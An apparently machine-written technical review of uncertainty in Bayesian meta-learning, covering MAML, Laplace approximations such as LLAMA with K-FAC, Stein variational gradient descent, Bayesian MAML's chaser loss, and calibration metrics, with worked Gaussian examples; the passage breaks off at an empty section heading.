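# Uncertainty in meta-learning: Bayesian MAML, PLATIPUS, amortised Bayesian inference, and the cost of adapting quickly

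## Few-shot learning and the need for uncertainty

Few-shot learning is machine learning from a handful of labelled examples, often one to ten per category. A neural network trained from scratch on such a small set will usually fit it perfectly and then fail on new cases. Most few-shot methods therefore rely on meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which the learner first trains on many small problems of the same kind and applies what they have in common to the next one. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues trace the idea back to 1987 in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020). Bayesian meta-learning also requires the learner to return a distribution over possible models when a few examples leave the answer uncertain, so that each prediction comes with a usable measure of how much to trust it.

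### Tasks, support sets and query sets

A task is one small learning problem from a family of related problems, such as telling five kinds of animal apart. Each task has two sets of labelled examples. The learner learns the task from the support set and is tested on the query set, which holds other examples of the same classes. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) describes two levels of learning. At the inner level, the learner learns a single task, and at the outer level, it builds up knowledge across tasks.

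The outer level runs during meta-training, the slow phase, which happens once. In each round, the learner adapts to a support set, then updates the shared knowledge using its errors on the matching query set. Adaptation, the fast phase, happens again for every new task. By then the shared knowledge is fixed, and the new task contains classes that never appeared in meta-training.

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, based their training procedure on the principle that training and test conditions must match. If the test presents five unfamiliar classes with one picture of each, training should consist of many rounds of the same form, called episodes. Hospedales and colleagues point out that when there are too few training tasks, the shared knowledge can overfit to those tasks and help little on new ones.

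### How MAML adapts

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, learns a good place to start. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it for any model that gradient descent can train. Meta-training produces one set of initial weights, θ, from which one or a few gradient steps should lead to good weights for a new task. (A gradient step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, the measure of error, most steeply.)

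A round of meta-training begins with a batch of tasks. For task i the learner computes the loss Lᵢ of the shared weights on the support set Sᵢ and takes a gradient step of size α. This is the inner update:

φᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ; Sᵢ)

The adapted weights φᵢ serve that task alone. The learner then computes their loss on the query set Qᵢ, adds up the query losses over the batch, and moves the starting weights so as to lower the total. This is the outer update, with a step size β of its own:

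θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(φᵢ; Qᵢ)

The adapted weights are no longer needed, and the next round starts with fresh tasks. After meta-training, adapting to a new task requires only the inner update.

The outer update takes more computation than the inner one because its gradient is with respect to θ, but the loss is evaluated at φᵢ, which was computed from a gradient at θ. With one inner step, the chain rule gives (I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(φᵢ; Qᵢ) for each task, where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. First-order MAML reduces the computation by dropping the term αHᵢ, and loses surprisingly little accuracy.

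Finn, Abbeel and Levine illustrated MAML with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own phase and an amplitude between 0.1 and 5, and a small network had to reproduce the wave from a few of its points. Ordinary pre-training on all the waves together did badly because the same input has different correct outputs in different tasks. The MAML network adapted from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the input range, the adapted curve followed the wave through the other half, so the starting weights had encoded the periodicity of the waves.

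### When several answers fit

For any support set, MAML returns a single set of adapted parameters, φ. This is enough when the examples determine the answer. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018), which introduced PLATIPUS, tests tasks where the examples leave the answer ambiguous. In the simplest task, the positive class is everything inside a circle of unknown centre and radius, and the support set is one positive point. Countless circles contain that point, but MAML drew just one, of about average size.

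A harder test used photographs of faces with labels for attributes such as hats. The rule behind each task combined two attributes, but the five positive examples shared three, so three pairs of attributes explained the examples equally well. MAML covered only one of the three pairs every time. Its accuracy was still the highest in the comparison, at 89.0%, because the test scored each classifier only on the explanation it fitted best. Accuracy alone therefore could not show that two other explanations fitted the same ten pictures.

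With a distribution over models, one can draw several and act on where they disagree. The most cautious action is to defer to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where control should pass to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. Finn, Xu and Levine add that a person could also look at the candidate models and pick the intended one. In active learning, the system requests a label for the input on which the candidates differ most, because that label is likely to eliminate some of them. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, disagreement can guide exploration by showing what is worth trying. Finn, Xu and Levine expected this to help but did not test it.

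*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) treats each patient as a task. The training set has 942 observations of 242 people, about four each. From such a history, the model must predict how severe the disease is at the time of a new brain scan, sometimes more than a decade later. A prediction based on only four old scans could badly mislead a clinician if it puts nearly all its probability on one stage of the disease.

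### The hierarchical model and the posterior predictive

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each task j its own weights φⱼ and lets all tasks share a prior, p(φ | θ), which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any examples arrive. Tasks influence one another only through θ. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, write the probability of the data from all tasks as

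p(all data | θ) = Πⱼ ∫ p(Dⱼ | φⱼ) p(φⱼ | θ) dφⱼ

where Dⱼ is the data of task j. Meta-training amounts to finding a θ that makes this product large. Statisticians call the procedure empirical Bayes, because the data themselves set the prior.

Adaptation is then an application of Bayes' rule. The posterior, the distribution over a task's weights once the support set S is known, is

p(φ | S, θ) = p(S | φ) p(φ | θ) / p(S | θ)

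The numerator multiplies the likelihood, which measures how well the weights explain the examples, by the prior. The denominator, the evidence, makes the whole integrate to one. To predict the label y of a new input x, the learner averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, S) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | S, θ) dφ

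MAML puts a single term, p(y | x, φ̂), in place of this integral, where φ̂ stands for the adapted weights.

As a simple example, suppose the task is to estimate a single unknown, the mean φ, and earlier tasks have produced the prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation is φ plus noise of variance 1. The support set is 0.2, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4, which sum to 6.

For Gaussians, precisions (one divided by the variance) add. The prior and each of the five observations contribute 1, so the posterior has precision 6 and variance 1/6. Its mean is the sum of the observations divided by the total precision, 6/6 = 1. This is below the data's average of 1.2 because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. A new observation differs from 1 because of both noise and the remaining uncertainty about φ, so its predictive variance is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6.

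*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls these two parts data uncertainty and model uncertainty. More examples reduce only model uncertainty. Here it equals 1/(n + 1) after n observations, which is 1/2 after one, 1/6 after five and 1/101 after a hundred. *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification* (2026) reports the same tendency in a neural model of dynamical systems, where the predictive spread shrank as the adaptation data grew.

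MAML's inner update also works on this task. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the update starts from the prior mean, 0, the gradient is −6, and a step of size 1/6 lands on 1, exactly the posterior mean. This agreement reflects a general link between MAML and Bayesian inference that Grant and colleagues proved. But the update outputs only the number 1 and loses the posterior variance of 1/6, so a prediction based on it has variance 1 instead of 7/6.

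### Why a neural network puts the integral out of reach

The example works because a Gaussian prior times a Gaussian likelihood is again Gaussian, so no numerical integration is needed. A neural network's output depends on its weights through many nonlinear layers, so the product of prior and likelihood has no standard form. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) identifies the evidence, the denominator of Bayes' rule, as a main obstacle because it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights.

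Trying every combination of weights quickly becomes infeasible, since ten trial values for each of a million weights would make 10 to the power of one million combinations. Random guessing works no better. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) explains that the regions that dominate the average occupy a share of the space that shrinks towards zero as the number of weights grows. There are usually several such regions, so a search that finds one may miss the rest.

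What remains is to draw M settings of the weights from the posterior and average their predictions:

p(y | x, S) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, φₘ)

The approximation improves as M grows, but each additional sample requires another forward pass. Drawing the samples is the hard part. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which yields samples from the true posterior if it runs long enough. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU processors. They explicitly presented the method as a research tool, not a practical one.

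With a support set of five images, each pass takes far less computation than in their experiments. But a meta-learner needs a posterior for every task, including every task in every meta-training batch. Grant and colleagues therefore warn that the hierarchical model alone does not provide an inference procedure or guarantee that inference is feasible for a deep network.

### Measuring uncertainty

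If exact inference is impossible, we need a way to judge the quality of an approximation. The usual standard is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, the probability of a correct answer, given confidence p, should equal p for every p between 0 and 1.

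Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns this into a number. It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin Bₘ, and weights the gaps by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, so their accuracy is 0.75. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, so their accuracy is also 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

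A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. On balanced tasks with five classes, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.2 has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions ignore the input. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does penalise such a classifier. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, usually averaged over the test cases, and lower is better. The uninformative classifier scores ln 5, about 1.61, on every case. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6 on that case, so NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. Expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Some papers also report the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, summed over the classes. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction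 to 2 for the worst.

NLL also measures the effect of the missing variance in the five-observation example. If the next observation is 3, the full predictive N(1, 7/6) has an NLL of 2.71 and the single-number version N(1, 1) has 2.92. If it is exactly 1, the narrower prediction does better, with 0.92 against 1.00. Averaged over observations drawn from the full predictive, the full version's NLL is lower by only 0.006. After one observation instead of five, the average difference is 0.047. The benefit is larger when there are fewer examples, but in this simple model it is modest even after a single observation.

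Neural networks vary in how well they do on these measures. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small older network but much more confident than its accuracy justified. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some newer families of image classifier are both accurate and well calibrated. Both studies tested networks trained on plentiful data, so neither shows how a network behaves after adapting to five images.

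### The miniImageNet test

Much of the evidence on few-shot learning comes from one benchmark, miniImageNet. Vinyals and colleagues assembled it from the much larger ImageNet collection so that experiments would fit in a computer's memory. It has 60,000 colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, 600 in each of 100 classes. They trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. Finn, Abbeel and Levine used a later split, with 64 classes for training and 36 for validation and testing.

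In the 5-way 1-shot test, each task has five classes that were not in the training set, with one labelled image of each. The learner must use these five images, called the support set, to assign each query image to one of the five classes. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. In the 5-way 5-shot test, the support set has 25 images.

| Method, 5-way 1-shot, as reported in 2017 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
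| Ordinary pre-training, then fine-tuning | 28.86% |
| Matching networks | 43.56% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% |
| MAML | 48.70% |

Later methods score far higher than these figures. Part of the rise has little to do with better meta-learning, since Huisman and colleagues found a strong relationship between network size and 1-shot accuracy. A fair comparison of methods therefore needs the same network for each. The 2017 result also shows why confidence matters in few-shot learning, because a learner that gets half its answers wrong is much more useful if its probabilities show which ones to check.

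### Three ways to approximate the posterior

Some methods infer an approximate distribution over the network's weights for each task, usually by building on MAML's gradient steps, as Bayesian MAML and PLATIPUS do. Others learn during meta-training to predict from the support set in one forward pass, without gradient steps on the new task. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025), for instance, uses a few examples and a shared model to set the rates at which parts of the network randomly switch off. Still others confine the uncertainty to a part of the model small enough for exact inference, so adapting only requires evaluating a formula like the one for the five observations, as in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

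## Laplace approximations around the adapted weights

MAML adapts to each task by finding a single setting of the weights, with no measure of uncertainty about them. The most direct way to recover that uncertainty is to infer a distribution over the weights separately for each new task. Advocates of this approach first argue that an inference procedure built from gradient steps puts few restrictions on the architecture, because gradient descent runs on any network that ordinary training can handle. Grant and colleagues point out that earlier hierarchical Bayesian models of few-shot learning, which used exact inference, sampling or variational methods, were applied to much simpler image tasks than those deep networks can solve.

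Gradient steps also fit the weights to the new task's own examples, and further steps can correct a poor start, which a single forward pass cannot do. *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification* uses a network to predict each task's parameters in one pass, but only as a starting point for gradient descent. The paper explains that the prediction alone can be inaccurate and badly calibrated when a new system behaves unlike the training systems.

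With few examples, a model adapted for many gradient steps overfits. Stopping early prevents this and, in Bayesian terms, acts as a prior. Huisman and colleagues note that ordinary MAML relies on early stopping, while a variant with many inner steps needs an explicit penalty.

### MAML as empirical Bayes

In the hierarchical model, meta-training should maximise the probability of the data from all tasks, which is a product of integrals over each task's weights. Grant and colleagues replace each integral with the likelihood at a single point, the adapted weights φ̂ⱼ. Taking the negative logarithm gives

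−log p(all data | θ) ≈ Σⱼ −log p(Qⱼ | φ̂ⱼ)

where Qⱼ is the query set of task j. If φ̂ⱼ comes from one gradient step on the support set, starting at θ, the right-hand side is MAML's outer loss. MAML is therefore already a form of empirical Bayes. It estimates the shared prior through θ and treats each task's posterior as a single point.

In linear regression, that point has an exact meaning. After k steps of gradient descent from θ, the weights minimise

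‖y − Xφ‖² + (φ − θ)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ − θ)

where X holds the inputs, y holds the targets, and Q (here a matrix, not a query set) depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs. The left-hand term measures the fit to the data. The other term is the penalty that a Gaussian prior with mean θ and covariance Q would add. Stopping after k steps thus gives exactly the most probable weights under that prior, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate.

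This explains why, in the five-observation example, one step of size α = 1/6 landed on the posterior mean. The loss there has second derivative 5, so each step covers a fraction 5α of the remaining distance to the data's average, 1.2. The implied prior variance after k steps is

q = [(1 − 5α)⁻ᵏ − 1] / 5

which is (6 − 1)/5 = 1 after one step, matching the N(0, 1) prior of the example. A second step moves the estimate to 7/6 and implies a prior variance of 7. A third implies 43. Each step loosens the prior and brings the estimate closer to the average of the data.

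The 5 in this formula is the number of observations. With one observation and the same step size, the implied variance would be 1/5 instead of 1. A genuine prior does not depend on the number of examples, so a fixed number of gradient steps corresponds to a fixed prior only if every task has a similar support set.

For a nonlinear network, the equivalence is not exact. A few gradient steps still leave the weights near θ, so early stopping acts like a prior centred there, but this prior is implicit and has no general formula. The adapted weights also may not be at the global maximum of the posterior.

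### From a point to a Gaussian

A single point is a good substitute for the integral only if the posterior has a sharp peak there. Grant and colleagues therefore proposed LLAMA, the Lightweight Laplace Approximation for Meta-Adaptation, which replaces the point with a Gaussian. For task j with data Xⱼ, let

E(φ) = −log p(Xⱼ | φ) − log p(φ | θ)

be the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior. At a peak of the posterior, φ*, the slope of E is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion has no linear term:

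E(φ) ≈ E(φ*) + ½ (φ − φ*)ᵀ Hⱼ (φ − φ*)

Here Hⱼ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of E at φ*. Under this approximation the posterior is a Gaussian with mean φ* and covariance Hⱼ⁻¹, which is narrow in directions where E curves steeply. The integral of a Gaussian has a known formula, which gives

∫ p(Xⱼ | φ) p(φ | θ) dφ ≈ p(Xⱼ | φ*) p(φ* | θ) det(Hⱼ / 2π)^(−1/2)

LLAMA uses the adapted weights φ̂ⱼ as φ*. Taking negative logarithms and dropping a constant turns the meta-training loss into

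Σⱼ [ −log p(Xⱼ | φ̂ⱼ) − log p(φ̂ⱼ | θ) + ½ log det Hⱼ ]

The likelihood term is MAML's loss, and the prior term keeps the adapted weights near θ. The new term, the log-determinant, is large when the loss rises steeply around φ̂ⱼ, so that only a small region of weights fits the data. Meta-training with this term favours initial weights from which adaptation ends in a broad basin.

In the five-observation example, the expansion is exact. H equals the posterior precision, 6, so the Gaussian restores the variance that MAML loses. In a deep network, a few gradient steps usually stop short of a peak. The slope at the stopping point is then not zero, so leaving out the linear term adds further error.

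### Approximating the curvature by layer

The Hessian of a network with d weights has d² entries, and computing its determinant takes time proportional to d³. LLAMA's image network has four convolutional layers, each with 64 filters of size 3 × 3. Such a layer with 64 input channels has 36,928 weights, including biases, so its part of the Hessian has about 1.36 billion entries. The Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, in which case the Gaussian does not exist.

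LLAMA therefore uses the Fisher information matrix, which is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Its curvature is never negative, but it has as many entries as the Hessian. To make it manageable, LLAMA uses Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training.

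K-FAC ignores correlations between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of the layer's inputs, a, and the derivatives of the loss at its outputs before the nonlinearity, g. K-FAC treats a and g as statistically independent, so that the block for layer l becomes

Fₗ ≈ Aₗ ⊗ Gₗ, with Aₗ = E[a aᵀ] and Gₗ = E[g gᵀ]

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. If A is m × m and G is n × n, then

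log det(A ⊗ G) = n log det A + m log det G

so LLAMA needs only the determinants of the two small factors, at a cost cubic in the size of each. The log-determinant for the network is the sum over layers.

Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, extended the method to convolutions. They also assumed that activations have the same statistics everywhere in the image and that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated. Their formula gives the 36,928-weight layer factors of size 577 × 577 and 64 × 64. Together these hold about 337,000 numbers, roughly 4,000 times fewer than the full block.

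Martens and Grosse call the independence assumption "a major approximation" and doubt that it would be exact under any realistic conditions. In a small digit classifier, however, the resulting approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the true Fisher matrix. They also found that the inverse of the Fisher matrix was roughly block-diagonal, although the matrix itself was not. This is somewhat reassuring for the Laplace approximation, whose covariance is an inverse. K-FAC is still widely used. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) rank it among the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning, but warn that it is tedious to implement and hard to test.

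LLAMA also has to approximate the prior. The prior implied by early stopping has no convenient form, so Grant and colleagues instead gave each weight an independent Gaussian prior with precision 0.001, or variance 1,000, which hardly constrains the weights. LLAMA's Laplace approximation therefore uses a different prior from the one in the linear-regression argument.

### Results and limits of LLAMA

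Grant and colleagues first tried LLAMA on sine waves. After adapting to ten points from a new wave, they drew several sets of weights from the Gaussian and plotted the function each set produced. All the samples were sinusoids, and they spread further apart when the ten points covered only one end of the input range. This is desirable, but they showed it only in plots, without measuring calibration.

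On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, LLAMA reached 49.40% ± 1.83, against 48.70% ± 1.84 for MAML (95% confidence intervals over 600 test tasks). LLAMA took nine hours to train and MAML took five. The weight on the log-determinant, chosen by cross-validation, was only one millionth. Grant and colleagues took the gain as a sign that a more accurate approximation of the integral would help further. But the difference of 0.70 points is well within the error bars, so the result is also consistent with no gain.

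The accuracy figure also does not measure how well the posterior represents uncertainty. Grant and colleagues assumed that the predictive distribution was narrow enough for a point estimate to represent it. The Gaussian influenced meta-training through the log-determinant, but the reported predictions did not average over it. They suggested that later work could use the Gaussian's variance for prediction.

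Grant and colleagues also warned that the Laplace approximation is inaccurate when the posterior is skewed or has several peaks. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it puts too much probability on one side of a skewed peak and too little on the other. If the posterior has two well-separated peaks of equal probability, a Gaussian around one of them misses half the probability. Ambiguous tasks can produce such posteriors, as with the face photographs that three pairs of attributes explained equally well. They suggested using a mixture of Gaussians but did not test one.

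### Laplace with fewer dimensions

Another way to reduce computation is to treat fewer weights as uncertain. In their model of Alzheimer's disease, Hoffmann and Klein apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer. A network takes a patient's history as input and outputs that layer's weights. The curvature of the loss on the same history gives the covariance of those weights. This adds one to two seconds per patient on an Apple M1 processor.

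The Laplace step reduced the expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18 on scans from 2016–2022, years after the training data, and from 0.28 to 0.18 on scans from 2023–2025. It did not reduce the error on scans from the training period (0.10 without it, 0.11 with it). The 2023–2025 result is weak evidence, because that test set has 11 observations and the error measure sorts them into 15 bins. Hoffmann and Klein also used a small part of the later data to set the prior variance. Negative log-likelihood was the same with and without the Laplace step in all three periods.

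Laplace approximations for language models can save computation in the same way. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, describes a method that fine-tunes small low-rank matrices added to a large network, then fits a Laplace approximation to only those matrices, again with K-FAC.

*Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification*, from July 2026, calculates the curvature exactly. System identification means using records of a physical system's behaviour to learn how it responds to inputs. Systems of one family often differ in only a few physical properties, such as mass or friction, so a few numbers should be enough to tell them apart. Meta-training learns a function P that turns a short vector φ into all the weights of a larger network. For sine waves that vary only in amplitude and phase, φ has two entries. For the Bouc–Wen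 benchmark, a simulated vibrating system with memory of its past motion, φ has 20 entries and the network has 244 weights.

For a new system, the encoder, the network that makes the one-pass prediction, supplies a starting value of φ. Gradient descent then looks for the minimum of

E(φ) = ½ ‖(y − F(u, P(φ))) / σ‖² + ½ ‖φ‖²

where u and y are the recorded inputs and outputs, F is the larger network and σ is the noise level. The posterior covariance is the inverse of the 20 × 20 Hessian at that minimum. The prior is an explicit standard Gaussian, so this approach needs neither LLAMA's substitute prior nor K-FAC. (The paper's printed formula omits both factors of ½. Used literally, it would halve the posterior variances.)

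The July 2026 paper compares the method with an otherwise similar one that returns a single φ. On 100 new sine waves, the method's average error was higher after one data point (0.634 against 0.548) but lower after two (0.086 against 0.121) and five (0.026 against 0.062). Errors varied so much between waves that each standard deviation exceeded its mean. On the Bouc–Wen benchmark, the two methods had similar accuracy for adaptation records of 100 to 5,000 samples.

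The Bouc–Wen experiments also measured coverage, the share of true outputs that fall inside the predicted intervals, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. The paper plots coverage against the length of the adaptation record and describes the intervals as properly calibrated, but its text gives no coverage percentages. The test used a single system, whose physical parameters lay within the training range.

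Several peaks can remain even after the dimension is reduced. Different combinations of the Bouc–Wen parameters can produce almost identical behaviour, especially when the record is short or the input excites only a narrow range of frequencies. A Gaussian around one combination may then understate the uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that its coverage test does not include this case, because even the shortest record was long enough to single out one peak. It proposes running the descent from several starting points and combining the resulting Gaussians.

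## Ensembles and Bayesian MAML

A Laplace approximation describes the posterior around one peak. An ensemble uses gradient descent from several starting points because this can find more than one peak. It keeps M complete sets of weights, called particles, adapts each to the new task and averages their predictions. This average has the same form as the sampling formula for the posterior predictive, but the particles are not guaranteed to be samples from the posterior.

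### Independent MAML models

A plain ensemble consists of M MAML models trained separately, each from its own random initial weights. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) uses this ensemble as its baseline and calls it EMAML.

Disagreement among the models shows how much a prediction depends on randomness in training. If several models fit the support set equally well but classify a query image differently, the support examples and earlier tasks do not determine its class. Agreement is weaker evidence that the class is determined, because each model gives only a single point estimate of the weights and nothing in training makes the models cover the range of plausible weights.

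In the five-observation example, any MAML model that starts at 0 and takes one step of size 1/6 lands on exactly 1. An ensemble of a hundred such models has variance 0, so it misses all of the posterior variance, which is 1/6. If a posterior has two peaks, independent models may end up on both, but the share on each peak depends on where the models start and need not match that peak's probability.

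### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed a gradient step that makes the particles spread out to match a target distribution. With a task's posterior as the target, the method (SVGD for short) moves particle i as follows:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (ε/M) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇ log p(φⱼ | S) + ∇ⱼ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ]

Here ε is the step size, ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to φⱼ, and k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two particles are. A common choice is k(φ, φ′) = exp(−‖φ − φ′‖² / h), which is 1 for identical particles and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls.

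The first term in the brackets moves particles towards higher posterior probability. Each particle follows a weighted sum of the gradients at all the particles, with more weight on those nearby. The second term repels particles from one another. For this kernel it equals (2/h)(φᵢ − φⱼ) k(φⱼ, φᵢ), which points from particle j to particle i. Without it, the particles would collapse onto the local peaks of the posterior.

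The rule needs only the gradient of the log posterior. The evidence, the integral that makes exact inference infeasible, drops out of this gradient because it does not depend on φ. Liu and Wang derived the rule from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The movement it gives reduces this divergence to the target faster than any other small movement the kernel can express.

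With one particle, the kernel equals 1 and the repulsion vanishes, which leaves ordinary gradient ascent on the log posterior, so a meta-learner that adapts by SVGD reduces to MAML when M = 1. With several particles, as h shrinks towards zero, the particles stop influencing one another and each climbs to a local peak, as in the plain ensemble.

Two particles are enough to see the effect in the five-observation example. The posterior is N(1, 1/6), so the gradient of its logarithm is −6(φ − 1). The particles come to rest at equal distances a on either side of 1, where attraction and repulsion balance. Solving for that point gives

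a² = (h/4) ln(1 + 2/(3h))

The variance of the pair is a². It is 0.161 for h = 10, close to the correct 0.167, but 0.128 for h = 1 and 0.051 for h = 0.1. The spread of a few particles therefore depends on the kernel as well as the posterior. A wide kernel works well here because the posterior has only one peak. If it had several, a wide kernel would mix gradients from particles climbing different peaks.

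### Joint starting particles

Bayesian MAML, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses SVGD as its inner update. Meta-training learns M starting particles, Θ₀, as a group. For each task, the learner takes n SVGD steps from Θ₀ on the support set, which gives the adapted particles φ₁ to φ_M. In the simpler of two versions, called Bayesian fast adaptation, the outer update then changes all the starting particles to increase

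log [ (1/M) Σₘ p(Q | φₘ) ]

where Q is the query set. SVGD makes no random draws, so gradients can pass back through its steps to Θ₀. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would also yield usable samples, but Kim and colleagues rejected such methods because they need many more steps, and the gradients would have to pass back through all of them.

This objective scores the average of the probabilities that the particles give to the correct query labels, whereas the plain ensemble scores each model separately. Suppose one of five particles gives the correct labels a probability of 1 and the other four give them a probability near 0. The average is about 1/5 and the loss is about ln 5, or 1.61, however wrong the other four are. A particle can therefore fit one explanation of the support set while others fit the alternatives.

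The prior in the SVGD target is a Gaussian with mean zero for every weight, and the particles infer its variance along with the weights. Nothing from meta-training enters this prior, so it is less informative than the name Bayesian MAML suggests. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) describes the starting particles as the prior, but they influence the result only because adaptation begins from them and soon stops, much as in MAML. Kim and Hospedales (2023), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Deep Few-Shot Meta Learning*, object more generally that existing Bayesian meta-learners use a single random variable for all tasks.

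### The chaser loss

Kim and colleagues saw a weakness in Bayesian fast adaptation. The inner update is Bayesian, but the outer update only adjusts the starting particles to minimise error on the training tasks' query sets. A deep network can overfit those sets, especially if there are few tasks. Multiplying the likelihoods of many query examples can also make the computation numerically unstable.

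Their full method therefore replaces the query likelihood with the chaser loss. For each task it takes these steps:

1. Starting from Θ₀, take n SVGD steps on the support set. The resulting particles are the chasers.
2. Starting from the chasers, take s more steps on the support and query sets together. These particles are the leaders.
3. Pair each chaser with the leader that came from it, and add up the squared distances between their weights.
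4. Move Θ₀ to reduce this sum, holding the leaders fixed.

The leaders approximate the ideal target, which is the true posterior given both sets of data. Kim and colleagues argue that this prevents overfitting across tasks because the leaders move towards a distribution, which keeps some uncertainty, instead of the weights with the lowest query error.

Suppose the five observations in the earlier example are the support set, and five query observations add up to 9, an average of 1.8. A single particle adapted on the support set is at 1. The query loss is lowest at 1.8, so ordinary meta-training would move the adapted particle to that value. The posterior given all ten observations has precision 11 and mean 15/11, about 1.36. A single leader run to convergence would stop at 1.36, and a group of leaders would also keep some spread around it.

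In the experiments, however, the leaders took only one extra step. For the sine waves, that step was a tenth the size of the chasers' step, which kept the leaders close to the chasers and stabilised training. With the same ratio here, the leader would move from 1 to 1.07, less than a fifth of the way to the posterior mean. The argument about the posterior applies to leaders that have nearly converged, so with one short step, some of the benefit may come from a more conservative outer update.

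### Sine waves and images

Kim and colleagues made the sine-wave regression problem harder by varying the frequency as well as the amplitude and phase between tasks, and by adding a little noise. The network had three layers of 40 units and adapted to each new wave from 5 or 10 points. They used either 100 or 1,000 training tasks to vary the risk of overfitting across tasks.

MAML and the independent ensemble overfitted severely when data were scarce, and the ensemble was only slightly better than a single model. Bayesian MAML had a lower squared error than an ensemble of the same size in all four settings, and more particles usually helped. This supports the claim about overfitting, but the comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the interaction between particles or from the outer loss, because the two methods differed in both.

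On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, all the particles shared one feature extractor to save memory, and each had its own final layer. Adaptation changed only that layer, so the posterior covered a small part of the network. The ensemble used the same setup, so its members were not fully independent in this test.

With 800,000 training tasks, Bayesian MAML was more accurate than the ensemble with both 5 and 10 particles. When Kim and colleagues cut the number of tasks to 10,000, the ensemble overfitted but Bayesian MAML still performed well. However, Bayesian MAML did slightly worse with 10 particles than with 5. Kim and colleagues suspected that SVGD was unstable, perhaps because it is sensitive to the kernel's settings, and they had seen similar behaviour in the original SVGD code. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the ensemble, which has no kernel, also did slightly worse with 10 models.

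### Active learning

Active learning tests the uncertainty more directly. Kim and colleagues adapted five particles to a 5-way 1-shot task and gave the learner a pool of 20 unlabelled images. At each round, the learner requested the label of the image with the highest predictive entropy,

H = −Σ_y p(y | x, S) log p(y | x, S)

where p is the average prediction of the particles. It added the labelled image to the support set, adapted again and continued until the pool was empty.

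Bayesian MAML was consistently more accurate than the ensemble, and its lead grew as more labels were added. Kim and colleagues concluded that Bayesian MAML had picked more informative images. They suggested that an early dip in performance came from choosing images without balancing the classes.

The growing lead does not fit this conclusion well. Choosing better images to label should matter most while the two methods have labels for different images. Once the pool is empty, both have labels for all 20 images, so any remaining lead must come from how they learn from the same data. High entropy also does not require disagreement between particles, because all five can make the same uncertain prediction for an ambiguous image.

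### Simulated locomotion

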